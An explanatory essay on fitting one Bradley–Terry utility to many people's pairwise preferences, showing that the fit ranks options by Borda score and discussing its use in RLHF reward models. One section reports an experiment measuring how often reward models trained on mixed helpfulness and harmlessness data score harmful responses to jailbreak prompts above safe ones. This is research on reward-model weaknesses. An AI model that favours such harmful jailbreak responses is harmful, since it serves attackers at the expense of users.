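# Fitting one utility to many people's preferences: whose preferences does it represent?

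## What does it mean to fit one utility to many people's preferences?

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one collective judgment. Elections do this with ballots. In statistics and machine learning, analysts often do it by fitting a model. They pool comparisons between pairs of options and look for the single list of numbers, one per option, that best predicts the choices. This list is called a *utility vector*, and a higher number means a more preferred option. Analysts use such fits to rate sports teams and compare consumer products, and AI companies use them to train language models on human judgments.

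If all the comparisons come from one person, the vector describes that person's tastes. If they come from many *contributors* (the people whose stated preferences are in the data) and the contributors disagree, the procedure still returns one vector, but its meaning is much less clear. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that fitting then goes beyond statistical estimation, because it settles trade-offs between competing values without showing which rule settled them.

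### From comparisons to scores

Most such fits rest on the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. The model links utilities to choices by a single formula:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

When options a and b have equal utility, a person is equally likely to pick either. The probability of picking a is 73% when its utility is 1 higher than b's, 88% when it is 2 higher and 95% when it is 3 higher. The difference in utility is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person picks a over b.

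Suppose one person compares a and b on a hundred separate occasions and picks a 73 times. Write d for the unknown gap u(a) − u(b), and σ(d) for the probability in the formula above. The probability of this record, for a given d, is proportional to σ(d)^73 × (1 − σ(d))^27. Maximum likelihood means choosing the d that makes this as large as possible. It is easier to take the logarithm, flip the sign and divide by the number of comparisons, which gives the *logistic loss*:

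L(d) = −0.73 log σ(d) − 0.27 log(1 − σ(d))

The loss is 0.693 at d = 0, 0.583 at d = 1 and 0.667 at d = 2, so the best gap is near 1. The loss is lowest where its slope, σ(d) − 0.73, is zero. At that point the fitted probability equals the observed choice rate, so d = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.995. With more options, the loss has a term for every comparison, and a computer adjusts all the scores together. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in score.

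Only the differences between utilities affect the predicted choices. The vectors (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (101, 100) predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them, and practitioners pick one by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

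The unit of utility is a convention too. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula by modeling a person who has a fixed utility for each option, adds random noise to each, and picks the option with the higher total. Doubling both the utilities and the noise changes no choice probability, so they set the noise scale to 1. A fitted gap of 1 therefore means that two options' utilities differ by an amount equal to the noise scale.

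If the person above had been perfectly consistent and picked a all hundred times, the loss would keep falling as d grew, so no finite gap would be best. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the condition for a finite fit, which goes back to Ford in 1957. However the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group must beat some option in the other at least once. When the data don't meet this condition, analysts can add a small penalty on large scores, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell do in their theoretical analysis in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The penalty guarantees a single finite answer, but its strength also affects the size of the gaps.

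### A free score for each option, or one set of weights

"One vector" can mean two things. In the simpler case, each option has its own score, which can take any value. Ten options need ten scores, of which only nine can vary freely once a convention fixes the zero point. This works for a short list of candidates or products.

A language model can write an unlimited number of responses, so the analyst cannot fit a separate utility for each one. Instead, the analyst describes each response by a list of features and fits one weight per feature. A response's utility is the weighted sum of its features. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write this as u(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y the response, φ the features and η the weights. The features come from inside a neural network, with 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter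 LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. In practice, engineers usually train the network and the weights together. The fitted function can score responses that no contributor has seen.

Features also restrict what the fit can express. In a small example from Dong and colleagues, two responses share the only feature the model uses, so they must receive the same score. The model therefore predicts an even split between them, although two thirds of the pooled judgments favour one. Giving every response its own score removes that restriction, but the scores still can't match every pattern of judgments. In the same example, the judgments favour the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each by two to one. No scores can match all three results, because score differences around a loop always add up to zero.

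The main reason to accept such limits, rather than estimate each pair separately, is that a single utility leaves fewer quantities to estimate. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs but need only 99 utility gaps. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) works through a toy case in which each response has a true score. The score-based estimate for a response uses every comparison that involves it, while a pair-by-pair estimate uses only the judgments on that pair, so its guaranteed accuracy is worse for the same number of labels. This advantage depends on the assumption that one set of scores underlies the data.

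### How preference data become mixed

A *source* is any separate origin of preference data. *Pooled data* are judgments from several sources, combined without a record of which source gave each one. Pooling happens in at least three ways, and one dataset can contain all of them.

In the most familiar case, many people contribute to the data. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 comparisons. Their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This is how often two people agreed, so it isn't comparable to the 73% choice rate in the worked fit. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, 73% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data rarely show directly which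 pairs people disagree about. Other datasets are much broader. PRISM, which Liu and colleagues use as their running example, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries.

A company may also merge whole datasets. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot system, reports training Bradley–Terry models on "consolidated preference datasets" and using the models' scores to guide the chatbot's training.

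Finally, contributors may be following different instructions. In Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked some crowdworkers to choose the more helpful of two responses. They asked others to try to provoke bad behaviour and mark the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one. A model trained mainly on one set of choices did much worse than chance at predicting the other. This means the two sets often conflicted, rather than being merely unrelated, since a refusal is harmless but frequently unhelpful.

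Bai and colleagues then trained a single model on the mixture, and it did reasonably well on both sets, especially in its larger versions. A likely reason is that the prompt indicates which task it came from. For example, a request for help with a bank robbery probably came from the harmlessness task. A model with enough features can then learn one pattern for such prompts and another for ordinary ones. But when two contributors read the same prompt under the same instructions and want different answers, the model can't use the prompt to tell their preferences apart.

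Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the judgments but is not an input to the fitted utility. It includes the contributor's identity, the instructions they received, and even the day of the week if that influences their choices. Instructions can also change between collecting the data and using it. For example, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, then asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

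A single fit can still make sense. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. Much of what the fit learned carried over to new people, although all the labelers had passed the same screening test.

### Three options and two groups

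As an example of the difficulty, suppose 60% of contributors rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. This list of everyone's preferences is the *profile*.

An analyst with pooled data does not see the profile. At best the analyst sees the *comparison shares*, the fraction of judgments on each pair that favour one option over the other:

| Pair | The 60% group | The 40% group | Comparison share |
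|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | prefers A | prefers B | 0.6 |
| A over C | prefers A | prefers C | 0.6 |
| B over C | prefers B | prefers B | 1.0 |

No utility vector reproduces these three numbers. The same share of contributors prefers A to B as prefers A to C, so a vector that matched both results would have to give B and C the same utility. But every contributor prefers B to C. The choice of loss determines how the fit distributes the resulting error across the three numbers.

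Each contributor in the example is consistent, so no one contributor's choices would yield a finite Bradley–Terry vector. The pooled choices do yield one, because C beats A in 40% of the comparisons between the two, which is enough to meet Ford's condition. The size of the gaps in the pooled vector comes entirely from the split between the groups. A hundred identical people who each chose A over B 60% of the time would produce the same share for that pair. The shares alone cannot settle the dispute over whether to read a split as error about a shared truth or as a real difference in values.

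Comparison shares can also lose information about rankings. For example, half of one population could rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while half of a second population ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every comparison share is 0.5 in both populations, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second.

### Order and strength

A ranking is *ordinal* information, which gives the order of the options but not the distances between them. *Cardinal* information includes the distances. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) uses the standard definition in economics, under which a utility function represents a person's preferences if it gives x at least as high a number as y exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y. So (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) represent the ranking A, B, C equally well. Recovering a utility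 from choices is therefore harder than recovering a preference.

The distances between utilities matter a great deal once several people are involved. Suppose that utilities are comparable between people, and that the 40% group assigns 10 to B, 9 to C and 0 to A. If the 60% group assigns 10 to A, 9 to B and 0 to C, the average utility is 6 for A and 9.4 for B. If the 60% group instead assigns only 1 to B, the average for B falls to 4.6, which is below A's, even though the rankings and comparison shares are the same in both cases.

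A Bradley–Terry fit infers the distance between two options' utilities from how often one is chosen over the other. If the choices come from one person whose answers vary, this frequency may be a fair proxy for strength of preference, since people tend to choose more consistently when the difference is large. With many people, the distance can be large even if most preferences are weak, because a 90% share can mean that nine people in ten slightly prefer the same option.

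A classical economic argument for a single cardinal utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) behaves as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. But the theorem concerns one decision-maker, and the RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* argues that human feedback on language models meets essentially none of the conditions. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic at high complexity, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

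### What the scores are for

Today, developers use such fits mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start from a language model that has learned to imitate text and train it further on good example answers. They then collect comparisons between its responses and fit a *reward model*, a utility function over responses built on features as above. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model itself to the same Bradley–Terry likelihood. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace human judgments with automatic checks. Liu and colleagues think RLHF is still necessary where quality is subjective, which is also where people are most likely to differ.

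The last stage uses the distances between scores, not only their order. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies each response's probability by exp(β × score), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. A larger β favours higher-scoring responses more strongly. With β at 10, a gap of 0.4 between two responses' scores multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by e⁴, or about 55. Training can therefore turn a modest majority among contributors into a model that almost always gives the response the majority prefers.

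The procedure turns many people's preferences into a collective verdict. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, any such procedure is called a *voting rule*. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes rules that pick one winner from rules that produce a full ranking. Plurality, for example, picks the option that the most people rank first, which is A in the three-option example. The Bradley–Terry fit with free scores is also a voting rule, and Halpern and colleagues show that it ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, a rule from the eighteenth century.

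RLHF only partly resembles an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters in the textbook setting rank every candidate on a fixed list. Contributors to RLHF each see only a few of the endless possible responses, and they may not be representative of the people the system affects. The fitted utility also has to score responses that nobody has judged.

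A voting rule takes the ballots as given. A *mechanism* is a broader notion that specifies what people may report and what outcome follows from each combination of reports, sometimes including payments. Mechanism design studies how people will behave once they understand these rules, and in particular whether they do best by reporting honestly. For example, a contributor who knows how a company will use the comparisons might have reason to distort their answers.

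In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues answer that it is the labelers, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers whose prompts made up most of the data. They add that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. The three-option example has the same problem. A is the best option for 60% of the contributors and the worst for the other 40%. A fit to the pooled comparisons will still give A, B and C one number each, which leaves open whose utility those numbers represent.

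## Whose utility does the fitted vector describe?

Suppose a dataset compares each pair in the three-option example equally often, and an analyst fits the Bradley–Terry model to the pooled shares. With A's score fixed at 0 by convention, B's score is about 0.31 and C's is about −1.24, so the fit ranks the options B, A, C. No contributor holds that ranking, since 60% rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

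| Pair | Share in the data | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction misses by about 18 percentage points, and for A against B the fit puts A's share below one half when the actual share is above it. But the errors cancel when each option's share is averaged over its two opponents. The prediction for A is 18 points too low against B and 18 points too high against C, so A's average share is 60% in both columns. B's average is 70% in both, and C's is 20%.

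### Why the fit ranks options by Borda score

These averages are *Borda scores*. An option's Borda score is its average comparison share against the other options, weighted by how often each one is the opponent. In the version for ranked ballots, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. In the example, A averages 1.2 points per ballot, B 1.4 and C 0.4. Dividing by two, the number of opponents, gives 60%, 70% and 20% again.

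Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fit always ranks options this way. Let D(z) be the probability that a comparison draws option z, with both sides drawn independently, and let p(a,z) be the share of judgments that favour a over z. The loss is

L(u) = −Σₐ Σ_z D(a) D(z) p(a,z) log σ(u(a) − u(z))

Consider what happens when one score, u(a), changes slightly. The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and p(z,a) equals 1 − p(a,z). Collecting the terms in which a appears on either side gives

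∂L/∂u(a) = D(a) Σ_z D(z) [σ(u(a) − u(z)) − p(a,z)]

At the minimum this slope is zero for every option, so

Σ_z D(z) σ(u(a) − u(z)) = Σ_z D(z) p(a,z)

The right-hand side is a's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the average share that the fit predicts for a. (Independent draws sometimes pair an option with itself. Counting this as a tie adds the same amount to both sides.)

Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − u(z)), the average share that the fit would predict for an option with fitted utility t. Every term rises with t, so f does too. By the equation above, the Borda score of every option a is f(u(a)). One option therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted utility.

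The proof assumes unlimited data, so that the observed shares match those in the population the comparisons come from. Each option must also have its own free score, so that the analyst can set each slope to zero separately. Every option's opponents must come from the same distribution, or f would differ between options. Finally, the loss must have a finite minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues remove this last condition by adding a penalty on large scores. When all pairs are equally common, the penalty adds a multiple of u(a) to f(u(a)). The sum still rises with u(a), so the order is unchanged.

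A reward model built on features violates the second assumption. If the model has one weight per feature, fitting it makes the prediction errors cancel for each feature, but not necessarily for each response.

The result goes back to Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others and tried his method on the New York tournament of 1924. His paper, *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, is usually dated 1929, although the statistician Mark Glickman dates it to 1928 in *Introductory note to 1928*. Zermelo proved that if everyone plays everyone else equally often, the fitted strengths rank players by total score. According to Glickman, Ford proved the same result independently in 1957, and Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that no other model based on differences in strength has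 this property. The Borda order therefore depends on the logistic curve, and an analyst who assumes bell-shaped noise instead can get a different ranking from the same data.

Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the closest early statement of the general theorem. Earlier authors had assumed that a Bradley–Terry model generated the comparison results. Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied the theorem to RLHF, where the comparisons come from people who may want different things.

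### An imaginary contributor

For a given schedule of comparisons, the fitted vector depends on the data only through each option's total number of wins. So in one precise sense, it is the utility of an imaginary person who answers with Bradley–Terry noise and chooses each option as often overall as the whole pool does. In the three-option example, this person likes B best and picks A over B 42% of the time.

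Very different populations can produce the same fitted utility vector. If judgments favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one, then every option wins half its comparisons and the fit gives all three the same score. A population that could not tell the options apart would produce the same scores.

Dong and colleagues measure how far a set of shares is from fitting any utility vector. They convert each share to log-odds and add the results around a loop of three options. Any utility vector implies a total of zero, but the total for the circle above is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The larger the total, the higher the loss must be, even for the best vector.

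Log-odds around a loop of options can fail to sum to zero even when majority preferences are transitive. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of people who each follow a Bradley–Terry model need not follow one itself. For example, suppose one contributor has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for three options and another is indifferent between them. Together they choose the first over the second 69% of the time, the second over the third 69% of the time, and the first over the third 74% of the time. The first two comparisons each have log-odds of 0.80, so a Bradley–Terry model would imply log-odds of 1.60 for the first over the third, but the pair's actual log-odds are 1.05.

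More detailed features do not solve this problem and can expose more of it. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The part from responses that the features cannot tell apart shrinks as features are added, while the part from inconsistent shares among the responses they do distinguish tends to grow. In tests on three real datasets (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench), total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A perfect fit could ignore an unhelpful feature, so limited data or imperfect training presumably explains why adding features sometimes increased the total loss.

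### How each contributor enters the average

When contributors answer consistently, each affects the Borda score only through their ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda score is the fraction of options it beats in each contributor's ranking, averaged over contributors. If someone's favourite becomes ten times as important to them, the scores don't change, because it was already at the top of their ranking.

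Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. The fitted utility ranks answers that mention the grant below answers that don't, however much the minority would gain. They add that ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can also be an advantage, since giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

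They also tested the theorem in a simulation. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. An option a at or above 0.8 had a utility of either 2a or zero, depending on a coin flip that was not an input to the fit. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number, so the best option on average is 1. But the Borda score rises to 0.9 just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and reaches only 0.55 at 1. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda score.

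The fit ranks options by their average utility if the hidden part of utility varies independently across options and has the same, reasonably regular distribution for each. When some options divide people more than others do, the fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

This explains why B wins in the three-option example. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five like blue best. The paper calls this result counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options, and note the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive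 ones. Whether B is a sensible compromise here depends on how strongly each group feels, which the comparison shares do not measure.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

The definition of the Borda score includes how often each option serves as the opponent, so the people who assemble a dataset affect the result even if they never express a preference. In the three-option example, B gets its lead from its comparisons with C, which it always wins. Suppose the dataset compares A and B w times as often as each other pair. For the fit to give A and B equal scores, their weighted wins must be equal:

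0.6w + 0.6 = 0.4w + 1

The solution is w = 2, so A comes first if the dataset compares A and B more than twice as often as each other pair. At three times as often, A's utility is about 0.12 higher than B's, and the fit predicts that A beats B 53% of the time. If the two options in each comparison are drawn independently, A comes first whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the draws. The contributors' opinions don't change across these cases.

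Collecting more data does not help, because the result depends on the proportions of different comparisons, not their number. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type assigns the responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. Both answer with Bradley–Terry noise. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, the fitted utility ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second. The second response has the higher average utility in both cases, at 5 compared with 4.5 for the first.

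In RLHF, the opponents are usually responses that a language model wrote. A developer therefore changes the distribution of opponents by switching models or by filtering out weak responses before showing them to contributors. Near-duplicate responses also change it.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The sample was 45% Republican and 48% Democratic, and the remaining 7% chose neither party or declined to say. Shirali and colleagues estimated a utility for each answer within each group and computed the Borda scores that pooled comparisons would give.

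The third answer came first, although each group ranked it only second or third. Averaging the groups' utilities, weighted by size, instead put "not at all likely" first, as Republicans alone did. A moderate change in how often each answer served as the opponent, shifting a fifth of the total probability, also changed the Borda winner. Other Pew questions showed similar differences. The respondents never compared the answers in pairs, so these results are calculated from real opinions, not fitted to real comparisons. They still show that a realistic degree of disagreement is enough to make the result depend on both who is counted and which comparisons are made.

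### What gives a source its weight

The comparison share for a pair is an average over judgments, not over people. A contributor who submits twice as many judgments on a pair as another contributor has twice the weight in that pair's share. In the three-option example, let x be the fraction of judgments that come from the group that ranks A first. If all pairs are equally common, A's shares against the other two options add up to 2x and B's add up to 2 − x, so A overtakes B when x passes two thirds. The group makes up 60% of the contributors, but x reaches two thirds if each of its members submits a third more judgments than each member of the other group. When a company merges datasets, the larger dataset gets more weight in the same way, whatever the reason for its size.

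A source also influences the fit only through the pairs it judges. Suppose that everyone judges A against C and B against C, but only the 60% group judges A against B. A's share of wins over B then rises from 60% to 100%. If the three pairs remain equally common, the wins add up to 1.6 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.4 for C. The fitted order is now the 60% group's ranking, although both groups contributed data on every option.

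People who choose more consistently also have more influence on the fitted vector. Someone who picks a over b 60% of the time moves the share of choices for a above one half by only a fifth as much as someone who always picks a. A person who picks at random pulls the share for every pair towards one half. If such people see all pairs equally often, they shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order.

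People choose more consistently when their preferences are strong, which gives those preferences some extra weight, but only up to a limit. If one contributor's utility for a is 2 higher than for b, and another's is 2 lower, their pooled share of choices for a is one half and the fitted gap is 0. If the first contributor's gap rises to 4, the average gap becomes 1 but the fitted gap is only 0.20. However strong that contributor's preference became, the fitted gap would not exceed 0.24.

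Noise can also change which option wins. In the example from Shirali and colleagues with two types of user, the first response is ahead when all three responses are equally common. If everyone's noise doubles, users act less reliably on the same underlying utilities, and the second response moves ahead.

### Taking majority labels first

When several people judge the same pair, a developer can replace their judgments with a single majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this and treat the minority's judgments as noise. The fit still ranks options by Borda score, but the share preferring one option to the other is now 0 or 1 for every pair. If all pairs are equally common, an option's score is the fraction of its opponents it beats by majority. Ranking options by this fraction is the *Copeland rule*, which Arthur Copeland proposed in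 1951.

In the three-option example, a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. No finite fit exists because A never loses, but adding a small penalty on large scores gives one that ranks the options A, B, C, which is the 60% group's complete ranking. The labels would be the same whether that group made up 51% or 99% of contributors.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) recommend this step in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They point out that the Copeland rule always ranks a *Condorcet winner* first, which is an option that a majority prefers to each other option. The ordinary fit does not, since it ranks B above A, the Condorcet winner. Majority labels also remove some of the dependence on sampling. When the two options in each comparison are drawn independently, a Condorcet winner gets the highest score no matter how often each opponent appears.

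Xiao and colleagues also use the result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. Most comparisons have only one labeler, so their shares are already 0 or 1, and the fit puts the Condorcet winner first without any extra step. The argument is correct for the recorded labels, but these labels may not reflect the majority's views. If one randomly chosen contributor judges each pair in the three-option example, A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time.

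A reward model also learns from many similar prompts labeled by different people, and it combines their judgments through shared features. If the prompts are similar enough, the model again fits something close to the shares in the population, and the Borda result is relevant again. A single label per comparison is therefore not equivalent to a majority vote.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one fit

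The best-known experiment on these effects concerns differences between instructions rather than between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the hidden context is the instruction each contributor followed. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness half, one on the harmlessness half and one on both.

They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each test pair had one safe and one harmful response to the same prompt. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. A second test measured how often each model agreed with contributors about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

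| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this using the Borda score. A harmful answer to a jailbreak is often much more helpful than a refusal, and its wins on helpfulness can outweigh its losses on harmlessness.

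The experiment clearly shows that mixing criteria has a drawback. It is weaker evidence for the Borda explanation, since almost any way of combining the two halves would produce a jailbreak rate between 3.7% and 52.4%. The reward models also used features, and the prompts differed between the halves, so the theorem applies only approximately. The simulation with numbers from 0 to 1 tests the Borda explanation more directly.

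Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that return a mean and a spread for each response, which let them estimate the share of variation in utility that depends on the response itself. That share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the combination. A developer can treat a drop like this as a sign that a dataset mixes different criteria, even if nobody recorded them.

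The jailbreak prompts date from 2023, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Shirali and colleagues have since extended the theory to direct preference optimization, a newer training method. They proved that it also favours responses in the order of their Borda scores, so skipping the separate reward model does not avoid the aggregation.

### The representative consumer

Economists have long asked a similar question about markets. Their models often replace millions of consumers with one "representative" consumer whose purchases equal their total. William Gorman's classic 1953 condition for this to work is that, at any given prices, everyone divides an extra dollar among goods in the same way. People may still differ in what they buy with the rest of their income. Under this condition, moving money from one person to another leaves total demand unchanged, so the group buys what a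 single person with its total income would.

A fitted vector passes the corresponding test if it stays the same when one contributor supplies more of the judgments and another supplies fewer. If contributors judge the same pairs equally often, they must all have the same Borda score for each option for the vector to pass. If they also answer consistently from a ranking, their rankings must be identical. In the three-option example, the scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0 in one group and 0, 1 and 0.5 in the other, so the fit depends on how many judgments each group supplies.

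Conditions like Gorman's are strict, and many economists doubt that real populations meet them. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that treating a varied group as one maximizing individual leads to conclusions that are "usually misleading and often wrong", even if every member of the group is a maximizer. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative can have preferences of the same form as the people it represents only under strong restrictions, including that each person's utility be linear in what they receive.

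The fitted vector has to meet a lower standard than a representative consumer, because it need only match each option's total wins, not the result for each pair. Such a vector exists for almost any pool, so its existence is no evidence that the contributors have anything in common. To find out whether they do, an analyst has to compare the predicted shares with the observed ones, and even a perfect match would not prove that the contributors agree.

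The rule for combining choices also affects whose utility the fitted one resembles. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, study organizations whose members vote on projects. They convert each member's utility into a probability of approval, combine the probabilities using the organization's rule, and infer the utility that would explain the organization's decisions.

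Suppose two members have utilities of 2 and −2 for approving a project, so they approve it with probabilities of 88% and 12%. If both must approve, the project passes 10.5% of the time and the organization's utility is about −2.1, close to the more reluctant member's. If either can approve it alone, the organization's utility is about 2.1, close to the more enthusiastic member's. Pooling their judgments, as a Bradley–Terry fit does, gives a utility of 0.

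## Is disagreement error about one truth, or a difference in values?

In the three-option example, 60% of contributors put A first and 40% put it last. The options may have a correct order and the 40% may be wrong about A, or everyone may know what they want and the two groups want different things. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012; first presented in 2005) describes both ways of understanding a vote. If preferences are personal, the goal of voting is to find a compromise that serves the voters' combined welfare. If some options really are better than others, votes are noisy estimates of the options' quality, and the goal is to infer that quality.

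*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) argues that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many people's comparisons assumes a common truth of this kind. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) makes the assumption explicitly. It gives each response a latent true value and attributes noise to people's subjective criteria, the different weights they give those criteria, and their poor perception of the differences between responses. Failing to notice a difference is an error, but many people would call differing criteria and priorities a difference in values.

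### Many fallible witnesses

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for treating voters as witnesses. Suppose one of two options is correct and each person independently picks it with probability 60%. In a group of three, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. *Condorcet's jury theorem* states that as the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if each person is right more than half the time, and 0 if each is right less than half the time.

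Independence is as important as accuracy. If all 101 people rely on the same mistaken report, their majority is no better than one person.

Suppose 100 contributors compare A and B, and 60 choose A. If each contributor is independently right 60% of the time, and A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds that A is correct are (0.6/0.4)^(60−40), or about 3,300 to 1. If the split instead comes from different values, these odds are meaningless, and the data show only that 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B.

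### The most likely ranking

With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle, so Condorcet looked for the most likely complete ranking. He assumed that a voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, and that errors are independent. Conitzer and Sandholm credit him with solving the cases of two and three options. Peyton Young solved the general case in 1988.

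Suppose a proposed ranking disagrees with k of the N pairwise judgments in the data. If that ranking were correct, the probability of the data would be

p^(N−k) × (1 − p)^k

Because p is larger than 1 − p, this is highest when k is lowest. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that disagrees with the fewest judgments, whatever the exact value of p. John Kemeny had proposed this rule in 1959, and the result is called the *Kemeny ranking*.

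In the three-option example, three of the five contributors rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Together they supply 15 pairwise judgments.

| Proposed ranking | Disagreements with the three | Disagreements with the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 2 | 11 |

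The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit gives B, A, C, because the two methods make different assumptions about error. Under Condorcet's assumption, people are equally likely to misjudge a close pair and a lopsided one, so the unanimous preference for B over C shows only that B belongs above C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is larger. Unanimity then suggests that B is far better than C, while A's 60% share against C suggests that A is only slightly better than C. Together these results outweigh the direct comparisons between A and B and put B above A.

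*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) describes a more general problem that includes both cases. Each pair of options has its own probability, and reversing a pair's more likely order lowers a ranking's log-likelihood by the size of that pair's log-odds. Finding the best ranking is then a weighted version of Kemeny's problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, sorting the options by score solves it.

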